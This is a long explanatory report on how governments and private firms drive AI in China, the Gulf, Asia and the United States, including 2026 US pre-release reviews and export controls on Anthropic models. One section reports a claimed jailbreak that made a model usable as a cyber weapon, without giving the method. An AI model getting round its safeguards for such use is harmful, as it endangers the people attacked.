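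China's case for AI is probably strongest on ageing. The country's population has shrunk for four years in a row, and its population over 60 is nearly as large as the entire US population. The State Council wants agents and robots to do dangerous or understaffed work, and AI to provide old people with care and company. Automation is further along in factories, where China had about two million robots in operation in 2024, more than five times the American number, according to CSIS. Lifting a frail person out of bed is much harder to automate than welding a car door. In the plan's chapter on ageing, officials rely mainly on conventional measures: more nursing beds, community services, long-term care insurance and a gradual rise in the retirement age, with smart devices in a supporting role.

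AI is less suited to fixing weak demand. Planners describe an "acute" mismatch between strong supply and weak demand, meaning that Chinese factories can make more than people at home will buy. The State Council hopes that AI phones, smart cars and household robots will tempt people to spend. There is some appetite for smart devices, which 38.7% of internet users bought online in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua. But a family that buys an AI phone instead of a washing machine does not raise total spending, and AI in factories increases supply, which already exceeds demand. Demand would recover only if the gains from AI reached households as wages, lower prices or public benefits. The planners also promise higher minimum wages and more income support, which may raise demand more than new devices would.

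Youth unemployment, which was about 19% in September 2026 according to VandeHei, is the hardest problem to reconcile with China's promise. The State Council expects AI to create new occupations and wants to steer investment towards innovations that create many jobs. But AI is best at the office work that many new graduates look for, including the entry-level jobs that Amodei worries about. China can have too few nurses and machine operators and too many graduates at the same time, so robots that relieve the shortage would not help the graduates.

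The planners seem to take the risk seriously. They promise graduates job placement and internships, and they want to survey AI's effect on employment regularly and create a mechanism to prevent large-scale unemployment. They also aim to keep urban unemployment below 5.5%, another "anticipatory" target.

China's record with such programmes gives some reason to expect that it will achieve part of what it promises. The United States Studies Centre judges Made in China 2025, a ten-year industrial plan from 2015, largely successful in electric vehicles, renewable power and railway equipment, with more mixed results in aircraft and in computer chips, which AI depends on. AI also has to work in schools, hospitals and government offices, where success is harder to define than in a car plant. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, argues in *China’s next five-year bet on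 AI* that embracing AI so completely does not guarantee success.

### The Gulf monarchies

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia want AI to help reduce their dependence on oil. The UAE appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017. In its National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031, the government aims to make the country one of the world's leaders in AI by that year. Officials chose to begin with fields where the country was already strong, including energy, logistics and tourism, and estimated that AI could add up to 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) to growth. They also invite foreign companies to test new systems in the country with the government's help.

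Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the seven emirates, wants to go furthest in using AI to run its government. Under its digital strategy for 2025 to 2027, it plans to spend 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) to become the world's first "AI-native" government, one that builds its procedures around AI instead of adding AI to existing ones. It intends to automate all its processes, introduce more than 200 AI applications and move its computing to a cloud under its own control. Officials expect this to create more than 5,000 jobs.

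This target is clearer than China's 70% target because a government can list its own processes. But automation does not guarantee better decisions. If a permit rule is unreasonable, software only applies it faster, and residents of Abu Dhabi cannot vote for someone who would change it.

Saudi Arabia's promise at first put little emphasis on AI. Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince and prime minister, launched Vision 2030 in 2016 to diversify the economy, with goals such as raising the government's non-oil revenue from 163 billion riyals to a trillion. AI gained a larger role with a national strategy in 2020. The strategy's goals were to rank among the top 15 countries in AI by 2030, train 20,000 specialists and attract about $20 billion in investment.

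Saudi Arabia's ambitions grew again in May 2025, when the crown prince launched Humain, an AI company that he chairs and the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns. Humain plans to work on everything from data centres to Arabic-language models, and announced a goal of 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030. In the same month, the Emirati company G42 and American partners including OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi within a planned five-gigawatt campus. They expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

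With these projects, both countries hope to sell computing power to the world much as they have sold oil. Altman's forecast supports the idea: if the price of intelligence falls towards the price of electricity, countries with cheap energy, spare land and a lot of capital should have an advantage. But under the same forecast, computing power would become a commodity that anyone with cheap electricity could supply, and its sellers would again depend on a price they do not control. The Gulf states would also rely on American permission to buy the chips. Washington approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors to each of the two companies in November 2025, but a later administration could refuse.

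Capacity that companies announced in 2025 is poor evidence of what they have running in late 2026. The Iran war of 2026 adds a risk that the official visions barely address. A large data centre is an easy target for missiles and drones, and much of the oil that pays for the projects leaves the Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz, which borders Iran. These dangers give investors reason to demand higher returns or build elsewhere, but they do not by themselves show that either government has delayed or abandoned a project.

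### India, Japan and South Korea

India's government adopted the slogan "AI for All" in its 2018 national strategy. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, wrote the strategy and chose to focus on health care, farming, education, cities and transport for their social value. It also hoped that solutions developed in India would suit other developing countries. The state's financial role is fairly small. In 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. Much of the money subsidises computing time that start-ups and researchers rent from private providers, so the government lowers the cost of entry and leaves most decisions about products to the market. Indian voters can also remove the government if the benefits reach only a narrow group, such as software engineers in Bengaluru.

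Japan and South Korea have ageing populations, as China does, but their governments are elected. The two countries differ in how firmly the state leads. Japan's parliament passed an AI promotion law in May 2025 that sets no fines for companies. The government wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and relies mainly on guidance and voluntary cooperation. South Korea's state is more directive. It selected five teams, led by companies such as Naver and LG, to compete for public support in building national AI models, and planned to drop the weaker ones in stages. President Lee Jae-myung had campaigned in 2025 on making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, with 100 trillion won (about $70 billion) of public and private investment. He needed voters' approval before he could begin, but the constitution bars him from a second term, so at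 the next presidential election they can judge only his party.

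## Who drives AI progress in practice, the state or private firms?

"State-led" describes what governments promise better than who does the work. Private companies train most of China's best models, and American companies build on decades of publicly funded research. It is more exact to ask who pays for AI, who owns it, who chooses its aims, and who can stop a project.

| | United States | China | Gulf monarchies |
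|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Technology companies, their investors and lenders | Technology companies and state telecoms firms, with help from state banks and local governments | State funds, largely from oil wealth |
| Who owns it? | Private shareholders | Private shareholders own most leading labs; the state owns the grid, the big banks and the telecoms firms | Sovereign wealth funds and companies close to the rulers |
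| Who chooses the aim? | Company leaders | Company leaders choose the products, the Communist Party sets national priorities | Rulers |
| Who can stop a project? | Company leaders, lenders, courts, regulators and local authorities | Company leaders, and the state if it wishes | Rulers, and Washington by withholding chips |

### The United States

Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital investments in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, took these figures from the companies' announcements. The total is up to $740 billion, most of it for data centres and chips, though some of Amazon's spending is for warehouses. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated that the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, or 84% of what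 they spent in all of 2024.

Until recently, large American technology companies could pay for AI development out of profits from advertising, software and online shopping. Now they also borrow. Five of them raised a net $163 billion of debt in the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025, according to *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 report by the American research firm Rhodium Group.

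Borrowing gives outsiders more say over AI companies' building plans, because lenders can refuse to finance the next data centre. A county board or a court can also block the site. On 30 October, worries about AI spending and a weak forecast from the chipmaker Intel cut the value of companies in the Nasdaq 100 index by more than $1 trillion, but a falling share price does not stop a data centre from being built, least of all at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

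Public money came much earlier. From the 1960s the Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, paid for much of the work at the AI laboratories of MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. In Canada, public grants supported Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks, the basis of today's models, when few companies were interested. Altman's description of a "flywheel" of AI profits omits this long period, when there were no profits. But public research budgets are now tiny compared with company spending. Although Washington has begun to take a more direct part, company leaders still decide which models to build.

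### China

The private companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot develop several of China's leading models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years of experience in China, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that neither the Chinese nor the American government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before the company became famous in January 2025. He doesn't document this, but if officials had planned a breakthrough, they would probably have given the company more chips.

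Estimates of China's AI investment depend on what is counted. The most useful is from Rhodium Group, which forecasts that Chinese companies will invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. Rhodium puts American data-centre investment at around $800 billion, nearly six times as much. The rating agency Moody's also expects leading Chinese technology companies to invest about $140 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*.

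Both estimates draw on the companies' own spending plans, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Rhodium's coverage is also unclear. Its list of 13 surveyed firms omits ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, yet its analysts name ByteDance's plan as the largest contributor to this year's increase. An earlier estimate gives Rhodium's figures some support. Researchers at Renmin University in Beijing expected technology and telecoms companies to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, close to the roughly 459 billion that Rhodium's growth rate implies.

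*China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) gives a much smaller figure for China, $12.4 billion of private AI investment in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States, about 23 times as much. Figures of this kind usually count what outside investors put into AI companies, so they miss the data centres that Alibaba builds from its own income and are a poor guide to China's total effort.

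The same money also buys more in China, where land, labour and construction cost less. The International Energy Agency, cited by Moody's, put data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 at 28 gigawatts in China and 52 in the United States. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) gives a newer building-by-building count of just over 24 gigawatts for China and notes that published estimates differ by a factor of 15. All these figures measure electrical power, and how much computing a gigawatt delivers depends on the chips.

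The three buildings already in operation at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, hold the equivalent of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated this in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. They counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much power four buildings could use, then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were inside.

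Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, and even the high end would be only about 12% of Colossus 2. They found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Comparing two sites reveals little about national totals, which may be spread over more or fewer buildings, but chip production also suggests that China is behind. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia.

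### What the Chinese state contributes

The Chinese state influences AI companies mostly indirectly, through the things they need and the customers they sell to. The central government sets adoption targets and tries to decide where data centres go. Since 2022 it has steered heavy computing work to western provinces, where land and electricity are cheaper. It is also building a national network that lets companies use spare data-centre capacity. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, credits both these measures and the labs' own technical work with helping to make Chinese models cheap.

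The State Council also told officials to use public procurement to support AI, to build up "patient capital" that can wait years for a return, and to share risks with investors. Procurement may matter beyond the money spent, because a city that buys an AI system for its hospitals also gives the supplier a customer to show to other cities.

In China, much of the state's help comes from regional governments, which offer land, renewable electricity, infrastructure subsidies, quick approvals and tax breaks. Shenzhen, a technology centre next to Hong Kong, set up a 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026) reports that state-linked funds have also become more important in Chinese AI venture deals.

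Nobody seems to have a reliable total for China's state support of AI. The central government's 2025 budget set aside 1.24 trillion yuan for science and technology, and at the end of 2024 small and medium-sized technology companies owed banks 3.27 trillion yuan. Both figures cover every kind of technology, so neither shows how much goes to AI, and the second counts loans, which must be repaid. Rhodium Group expects that even a more aggressive state investment programme would go mainly to chips, leaving the labs that train models to find money elsewhere.

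Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said "we simply can't afford to train the largest models". He would be unlikely to say that if the company had full state backing, although he may also have had an interest in making it seem short of money.

The Chinese state can still block what private firms want to do. According to Brookings, after Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect China's own chip industry, even though the labs badly needed computing power. Shipments began only in August 2026. Graylin adds that the government pushed some leading labs to adapt their models to domestic chips before release. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. Private ownership in China is real, but it protects firms from the government much less than it does in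 the United States.

### The Gulf monarchies

The term "state-led" fits the Gulf best. In Saudi Arabia, the crown prince chairs both the AI company Humain and the sovereign wealth fund that owns it, the Public Investment Fund (PIF). He can therefore set the national strategy, approve the funding and direct the company that spends it.

Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, and the AI company G42 founded an investment company called MGX in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs both MGX and G42. G42 operates as a business and has private shareholders, including Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024, but it would be odd to call it independent of the state.

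This structure lets rulers act quickly, since they need no vote in an elected parliament to build a data centre. They can also accept years of losses that would alarm ordinary shareholders, and change their minds without much public explanation. Saudi Arabia has already scaled back The Line, a planned desert city that the crown prince once presented as a model for urban life, so a ruler's personal support does not guarantee that a project will survive.

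The rulers have much less control over the technology. Humain and G42 plan their largest sites around American chips, which require export licences from Washington. Before Microsoft invested, G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and cut its ties to Chinese companies. The choice shows how much Abu Dhabi valued access to American technology, and how far the American government could influence a company it did not own.

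The two countries depend less on foreign suppliers for models than for chips. Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute trains the Falcon family of models, and Humain develops an Arabic model called ALLaM. Neither is among the world's best, and users who want the best models must turn to American companies. Open-weight models partly reduce this dependence. In 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model they built on Alibaba's Qwen. A developer who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it even if relations with its maker's government worsen, but still needs chips to run it.

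MGX, a Gulf state-backed investor, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, and is a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project in the United States. So some of the progress that the abundance narrative credits to private enterprise depends on state capital. However, MGX holds minority stakes, and there is little public evidence that it influences what the labs build.

### Does planning or competition explain China's success?

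Chinese models trail the best American ones by about seven months, according to an Epoch AI comparison cited in BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026). Graylin puts the gap at two to three months. Either gap would be small for an industry with about a sixth of the American investment and much weaker chips. Some observers credit central planning for China's progress, while others credit competition among firms.

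The best evidence for state planning is in electricity. China generated about 32% of the world's electricity in 2023, more than twice as much as the United States, according to CSIS. State-owned companies run the grid and most of the large power plants, and they can build ahead of demand, which private utilities rarely do. Tian and Wen (2026) argue in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that this expansion could help China narrow the gap in AI. So far it has mostly made room for future growth. Horinger has power but still falls far behind Colossus 2 because it lacks better chips.

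Chips are harder to cite as evidence that planning works. The Chinese state has made them a funding priority for more than a decade, yet they are where China lags most. This does not prove that planning failed, because American, Dutch and Japanese export rules keep Chinese factories from buying the best manufacturing equipment, and governments tend to spend most on the hardest problems. Without state support, Huawei might be even further behind.

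The case that competition drives AI progress is strongest in model development. Chinese labs found ways to get more out of scarce computing power. Many use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only the parts of a model needed for a given input, and DeepSeek developed a way to compress the information a model holds in memory while it runs. Others store a model's numbers less precisely, which saves memory with little loss of quality. No ministry appears to have ordered any of these advances, but labs that had to undercut one another had good reason to look for them.

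Open-weight models allow a more direct test, because both camps claim them. Osaji points to official support for openness dating back to the 2017 national AI plan. Graylin calls open release an unplanned result of commercial rivalry, and the companies did have different motives. Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud service, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its products. If the state had imposed openness, every large company would probably have complied. But ByteDance keeps its popular chatbot Doubao closed, and Alibaba's managers are debating whether to protect revenue by releasing less. Officials encourage and reward openness, but the companies seem to make the decision, at least for now.

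Two other causes fit neither explanation. American export controls created much of the scarcity that made efficiency so valuable. Some Chinese labs may also have learned from American models through distillation, training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic has accused three of them, including DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation. Brookings considers distillation only a partial explanation, since Chinese labs also publish technical reports with innovations that American AI leaders recognise as genuine.

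Planning and competition may also work together. Chinese industrial policy often supports a whole sector instead of a single company, and about 80% of the support comes from local governments, according to CSIS. When many cities each back a local firm, the country ends up with many competitors. "Central planning" is therefore a misleading name for much of what the Chinese state does, because Beijing chooses the sector and provinces then compete to build it. By contrast, the American government's stake in Intel supports one company.

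The same method keeps profits low. The electric vehicle industry's total profits fell by a third between 2017 and 2024, even as it became a world leader. AI companies may be heading the same way. Stan reports that all of China's AI models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the combined revenue OpenAI and Anthropic report, and less than 8% of what Chinese companies are spending on infrastructure. The labs have depended on a strong stock market to cover the difference, but China's main technology index fell 43% between late July and November 2026. If private investors stay away, Beijing will have to either let some labs fail or fund them itself. Funding them would make Chinese AI far more state-led than it is today.

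## Is Silicon Valley moving towards partnership with the state?

The US government is also becoming more involved in AI, even though American companies have far less trouble raising money than Chinese ones. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, lists statism and central planning among the enemies of progress. Belsunces Gonçalves reads the manifesto as cyberlibertarian, meaning it treats technology and free markets as the source of freedom and democratic governments as an obstacle to both.

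But Andreessen never quite believed that governments should stay out. Four months before the manifesto, in an essay against AI safety regulation, he called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI and said he wanted American companies, scientists and governments to work together to prevent it. He objected much more to the state restricting AI companies than to the state helping them, so later requests for public land, power and diplomacy were less of a reversal than the manifesto suggests.

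### From Stargate to the Genesis Mission

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle joined him at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Trump put no public money into it, but he offered to use emergency declarations to help the companies get enough electricity.

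In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a Biden-era rule that would have capped how many advanced chips many countries could buy. That same week, Trump toured the Gulf with executives including Sam Altman, and companies announced large data centres in Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi.

The AI Action Plan followed in July. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the industry's lobbying, describes the plan's aim as "global dominance" through the wide adoption of American technology. The plan called for fewer regulations, faster approval of infrastructure, pressure on the states not to regulate AI, and more government purchases, especially by the Defense Department. Trump opened federal land to data centres in a separate order.

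In August 2025 the US government became a part-owner of Intel. It converted grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to subsidise American chip factories, into a 9.9% stake at $20.47 a share, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The stake cost about $8.9 billion, all of which the government had already awarded to Intel. Officials took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. That month, Nvidia and AMD also agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for export licences, which they needed because of restrictions the government had imposed.

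Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, ordering the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research. Within a month, the department had signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. Of these steps, the mission looks most like a Chinese plan, because officials chose the problems, such as nuclear fusion and critical materials, and then recruited companies to work on them.

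After OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee loans for data centres, Altman quickly said that OpenAI did not want such guarantees. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, also ruled out a federal bailout that month.

### Who used the race with China, and for what?

Companies justified many of their requests by pointing to China. The day after the inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". In its proposals for the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the country to support every policy it wanted. The table draws on Transformer's account of who made this argument.

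| Who | What they wanted | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2018 | No strict limits on technologies such as facial recognition | A freer hand for Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal |
| Scale AI and Palantir | More military spending on AI | Defence contracts, worth up to $10 billion in Palantir's case |
| Dario Amodei | Tighter controls on chip exports | Weaker Chinese competitors for Anthropic |
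| Nvidia | Looser controls on chip exports | More foreign customers |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Andreessen's investment firm, 2024 | The defeat of SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests | Lower costs for the AI companies it invests in |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, 2024 | A trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy | Returns for the hedge fund he then launched, which invests in chips, energy and data centres |
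| OpenAI, 2025 | Faster data-centre construction, government purchases, freer use of copyrighted text | Lower costs and a large customer |

Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world, while Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. The rivalry alone therefore does not show which policy is right, and each policy also suits the company that favors it.

Both men may still be sincere. Amodei has held his view consistently, and someone who believes that AI will decide the balance of power has good reason to found an AI company and to worry about China. Altman's record gives more reason for suspicion. According to the New Yorker, as cited by Transformer, he told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim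 was a sales pitch.

It is hard to say how much the argument affected policy. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but AI was improving so quickly that the request would probably have grown anyway. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his main objection was that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. Transformer also has a stake in the debate, which it discloses. Its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, supported some of the research groups that shaped the Biden administration's chip controls.

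### The government intervenes in model releases

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked a Biden-era requirement for AI companies to give the government their safety test results. His administration changed course after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. By early May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

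Trump planned to sign a broad executive order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology leaders and from Sacks, who had by then left the White House. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the version Trump signed on 2 June as narrower. Under that order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", whom they can choose together with officials. The order describes the arrangement as voluntary and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

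Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. No government had used export controls on an AI model before. Anthropic's chief executive had argued for export controls on chips more prominently than any other company's.

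The two sides disagree about what prompted the order. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards that made it usable as a cyber weapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Tech Policy Press mentions another possible reason, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That account comes from a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which version is right.

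Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set conditions requiring Anthropic to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Fable returned to the public on 1 July, after 19 days.

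Meanwhile, the government had asked OpenAI to limit a release rather than ordering it to. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers, saying the government had requested this. Quartz (2026) reported that the request came from two White House offices, that the first group had 20 partners, and that Altman told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step but opposed making it the "long-term default".

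After further government tests, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) quotes a source as saying that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". Yet Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without approval. If the denial and the reported warning are both accurate, OpenAI was legally free to release the model but had good reason to expect repercussions.

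The administration then tried to formalize the arrangement. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, cites people familiar with the plans who expected that companies would need explicit approval for the partners they give early access. Officials again called all such cooperation voluntary. They completed the framework in August, but it was still secret on 13 October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of companies attended the briefing on it, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left out open-source developers. Small labs that do not know the framework's standards cannot prepare for a review.

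### Was the order to Anthropic lawful?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, officials relied on two provisions that fit the case poorly. One concerns military-intelligence uses in listed countries such as China and Russia, yet the order applied to foreign nationals from any country. The other concerns interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

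It is also doubtful that using a model counts as receiving an export. Under American rules, releasing technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it, even inside the United States. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights (its parameters), and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could respond that rivals can copy a model's abilities through distillation without seeing its weights. But Harvard Law Review points out that the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country already exempts the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the original code.

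Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more favourable to the government. He thought its case was plausible on its face, particularly for the weights and perhaps for answers that would help someone build a cyber weapon. But he wrote before the letter became public, and he doubted that the rules covered all remote use. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already applied. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never decide the question.

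OpenAI received no comparable legal order. Just Security argues that mandatory licensing would need either an existing statute, which Trump's June order did not cite, or a new law from Congress. Anthropic does not oppose such a law in principle. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic complained that officials had acted without a transparent process or clear technical standards.

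### State capitalism, or a state that clears the way?

Some observers conclude that the United States is moving towards state capitalism, in which the government owns parts of private companies and steers them. American Action Forum's *AI*, a critique from a centre-right think tank, reports that the Trump administration has taken stakes in more than a dozen companies. The government can veto plant closures at U.S. Steel through a "golden share", and it has bought into nine quantum computer developers, including IBM, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). Politicians and OpenAI's Sam Altman have also proposed public stakes in the AI labs.

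Government vetting of model releases adds to this case. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from the left that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other lab. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the right, and complains that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that such vetting could come to resemble Beijing's control over which AI products people may use.

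The other reading is that companies still set the aim and the state mostly removes obstacles. Most of the steps in 2025 fit this reading. The Intel stake cost little more than 1% of what the four largest American spenders plan to invest in 2026, and Intel makes chips, not frontier models. Even the interventions of 2026 had a clearer effect on when the public could use a model than on what the labs were building. Technology leaders also helped stop an order they disliked. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra under a voluntary review whose terms disclaimed any power of preclearance, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026).

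The second reading is more accurate about money and aims, and the first about who can stop a project. American labs are now somewhat like Alibaba or DeepSeek, whose leaders choose the products but know that officials can intervene. But the American labs have much better means of resisting. Anthropic publicly criticised the order on the day it arrived, and another company sued the government.

The argument that America must beat China in AI may also limit how far the administration goes in controlling AI companies. In June Sacks defended the controls on Anthropic as a last resort. In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that nearly matched Fable and GPT-5.6, he warned that America would lose the race "if we bog ourselves down". Companies can now argue for less supervision by citing the competition with China that they once cited when asking for support.

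Several kinds of evidence would help to decide between the two readings:

- **Changes to the models.** Altman said that OpenAI made many changes to GPT-5.6 during its talks with officials, but Fortune (2026) reported that he gave no details. Extra safeguards would fit a government concerned with security. If officials had told OpenAI which abilities to develop or which political views to favour, that would point to state direction.
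- **The price of refusal.** By Sacks's account, Anthropic refused a request and then faced export controls. But it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to label it a "supply chain risk", so its treatment may say little about other labs. If a lab in better standing released a model against official advice and suffered no penalty, the word "voluntary" would be more believable.
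- **The text of the framework.** It may simply set out how to arrange tests, or it may tie government contracts and export licences to participation.
- **The use of public shares.** At Intel, the government has promised to be a mostly passive owner. State capitalism would be a better description if officials began to choose its customers, factory sites or managers.
- **The source of the money.** If investors lost confidence and Washington guaranteed the labs' debts after all, it would have both a reason and the means to influence what they build.

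## How would the gains reach people in the American proposals?

A government that owns part of an AI company can use its shares to influence the company, or it can pay the returns to its citizens. Without such payments, few Americans would receive much of AI's profits. The richest 10% own 93% of all shares held by Americans, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

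American proposals would share the gains through cheap or free access to AI, new jobs and businesses, taxes on capital or automated labour, and public ownership of shares. All four appear in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper that OpenAI published in April 2026. OpenAI called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". By June it had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers for grants of up to $100,000. OpenAI is willing to discuss these ideas, but the paper gives no tax rates, fund size or timetable, so it is unclear how much the company would pay.

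### Free access to AI

OpenAI proposes a "Right to AI", which would treat basic access much as governments treat literacy, with free or low-cost places to use it. It would not guarantee access to the best AI. The company says some systems may need restrictions for safety, and that people should be able to take part in the economy without the most powerful models. Zuckerberg plans to give billions of people a free agent and auction additional computing power, which would also leave the best service to those who can pay.

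Free access makes people richer when it replaces something they would have paid for. Someone who asks an AI model to check a contract instead of paying a lawyer $500 is $500 better off, and no government has to collect or distribute any money. But the lawyer loses $500 of income. Free AI also does little to reduce some of the largest household bills, such as rent. It cannot create more land in an expensive city, and a tenant who has lost a job still needs money to pay the landlord.

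A company can also withdraw what it gives away, or fill it with advertising. A real right to AI would need a law and someone to pay for it, and OpenAI's paper includes no source of funding.

### Jobs, businesses and workplace benefits

OpenAI suggests very small grants and shared administrative support for people who want to start a business with AI. This could help someone with a good idea and no savings. But if every competitor can use the same AI, much of the benefit will probably go to customers through lower prices, and the owners may earn little.

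OpenAI also wants employers to offer "efficiency dividends", which would go to staff rather than the public. A company that saves money with AI would put some of it into pensions, health care or bonuses, or try a four-day week. The company would not have to do this, and the benefits would go only to people who still work there, so call-centre staff replaced by AI would get none.

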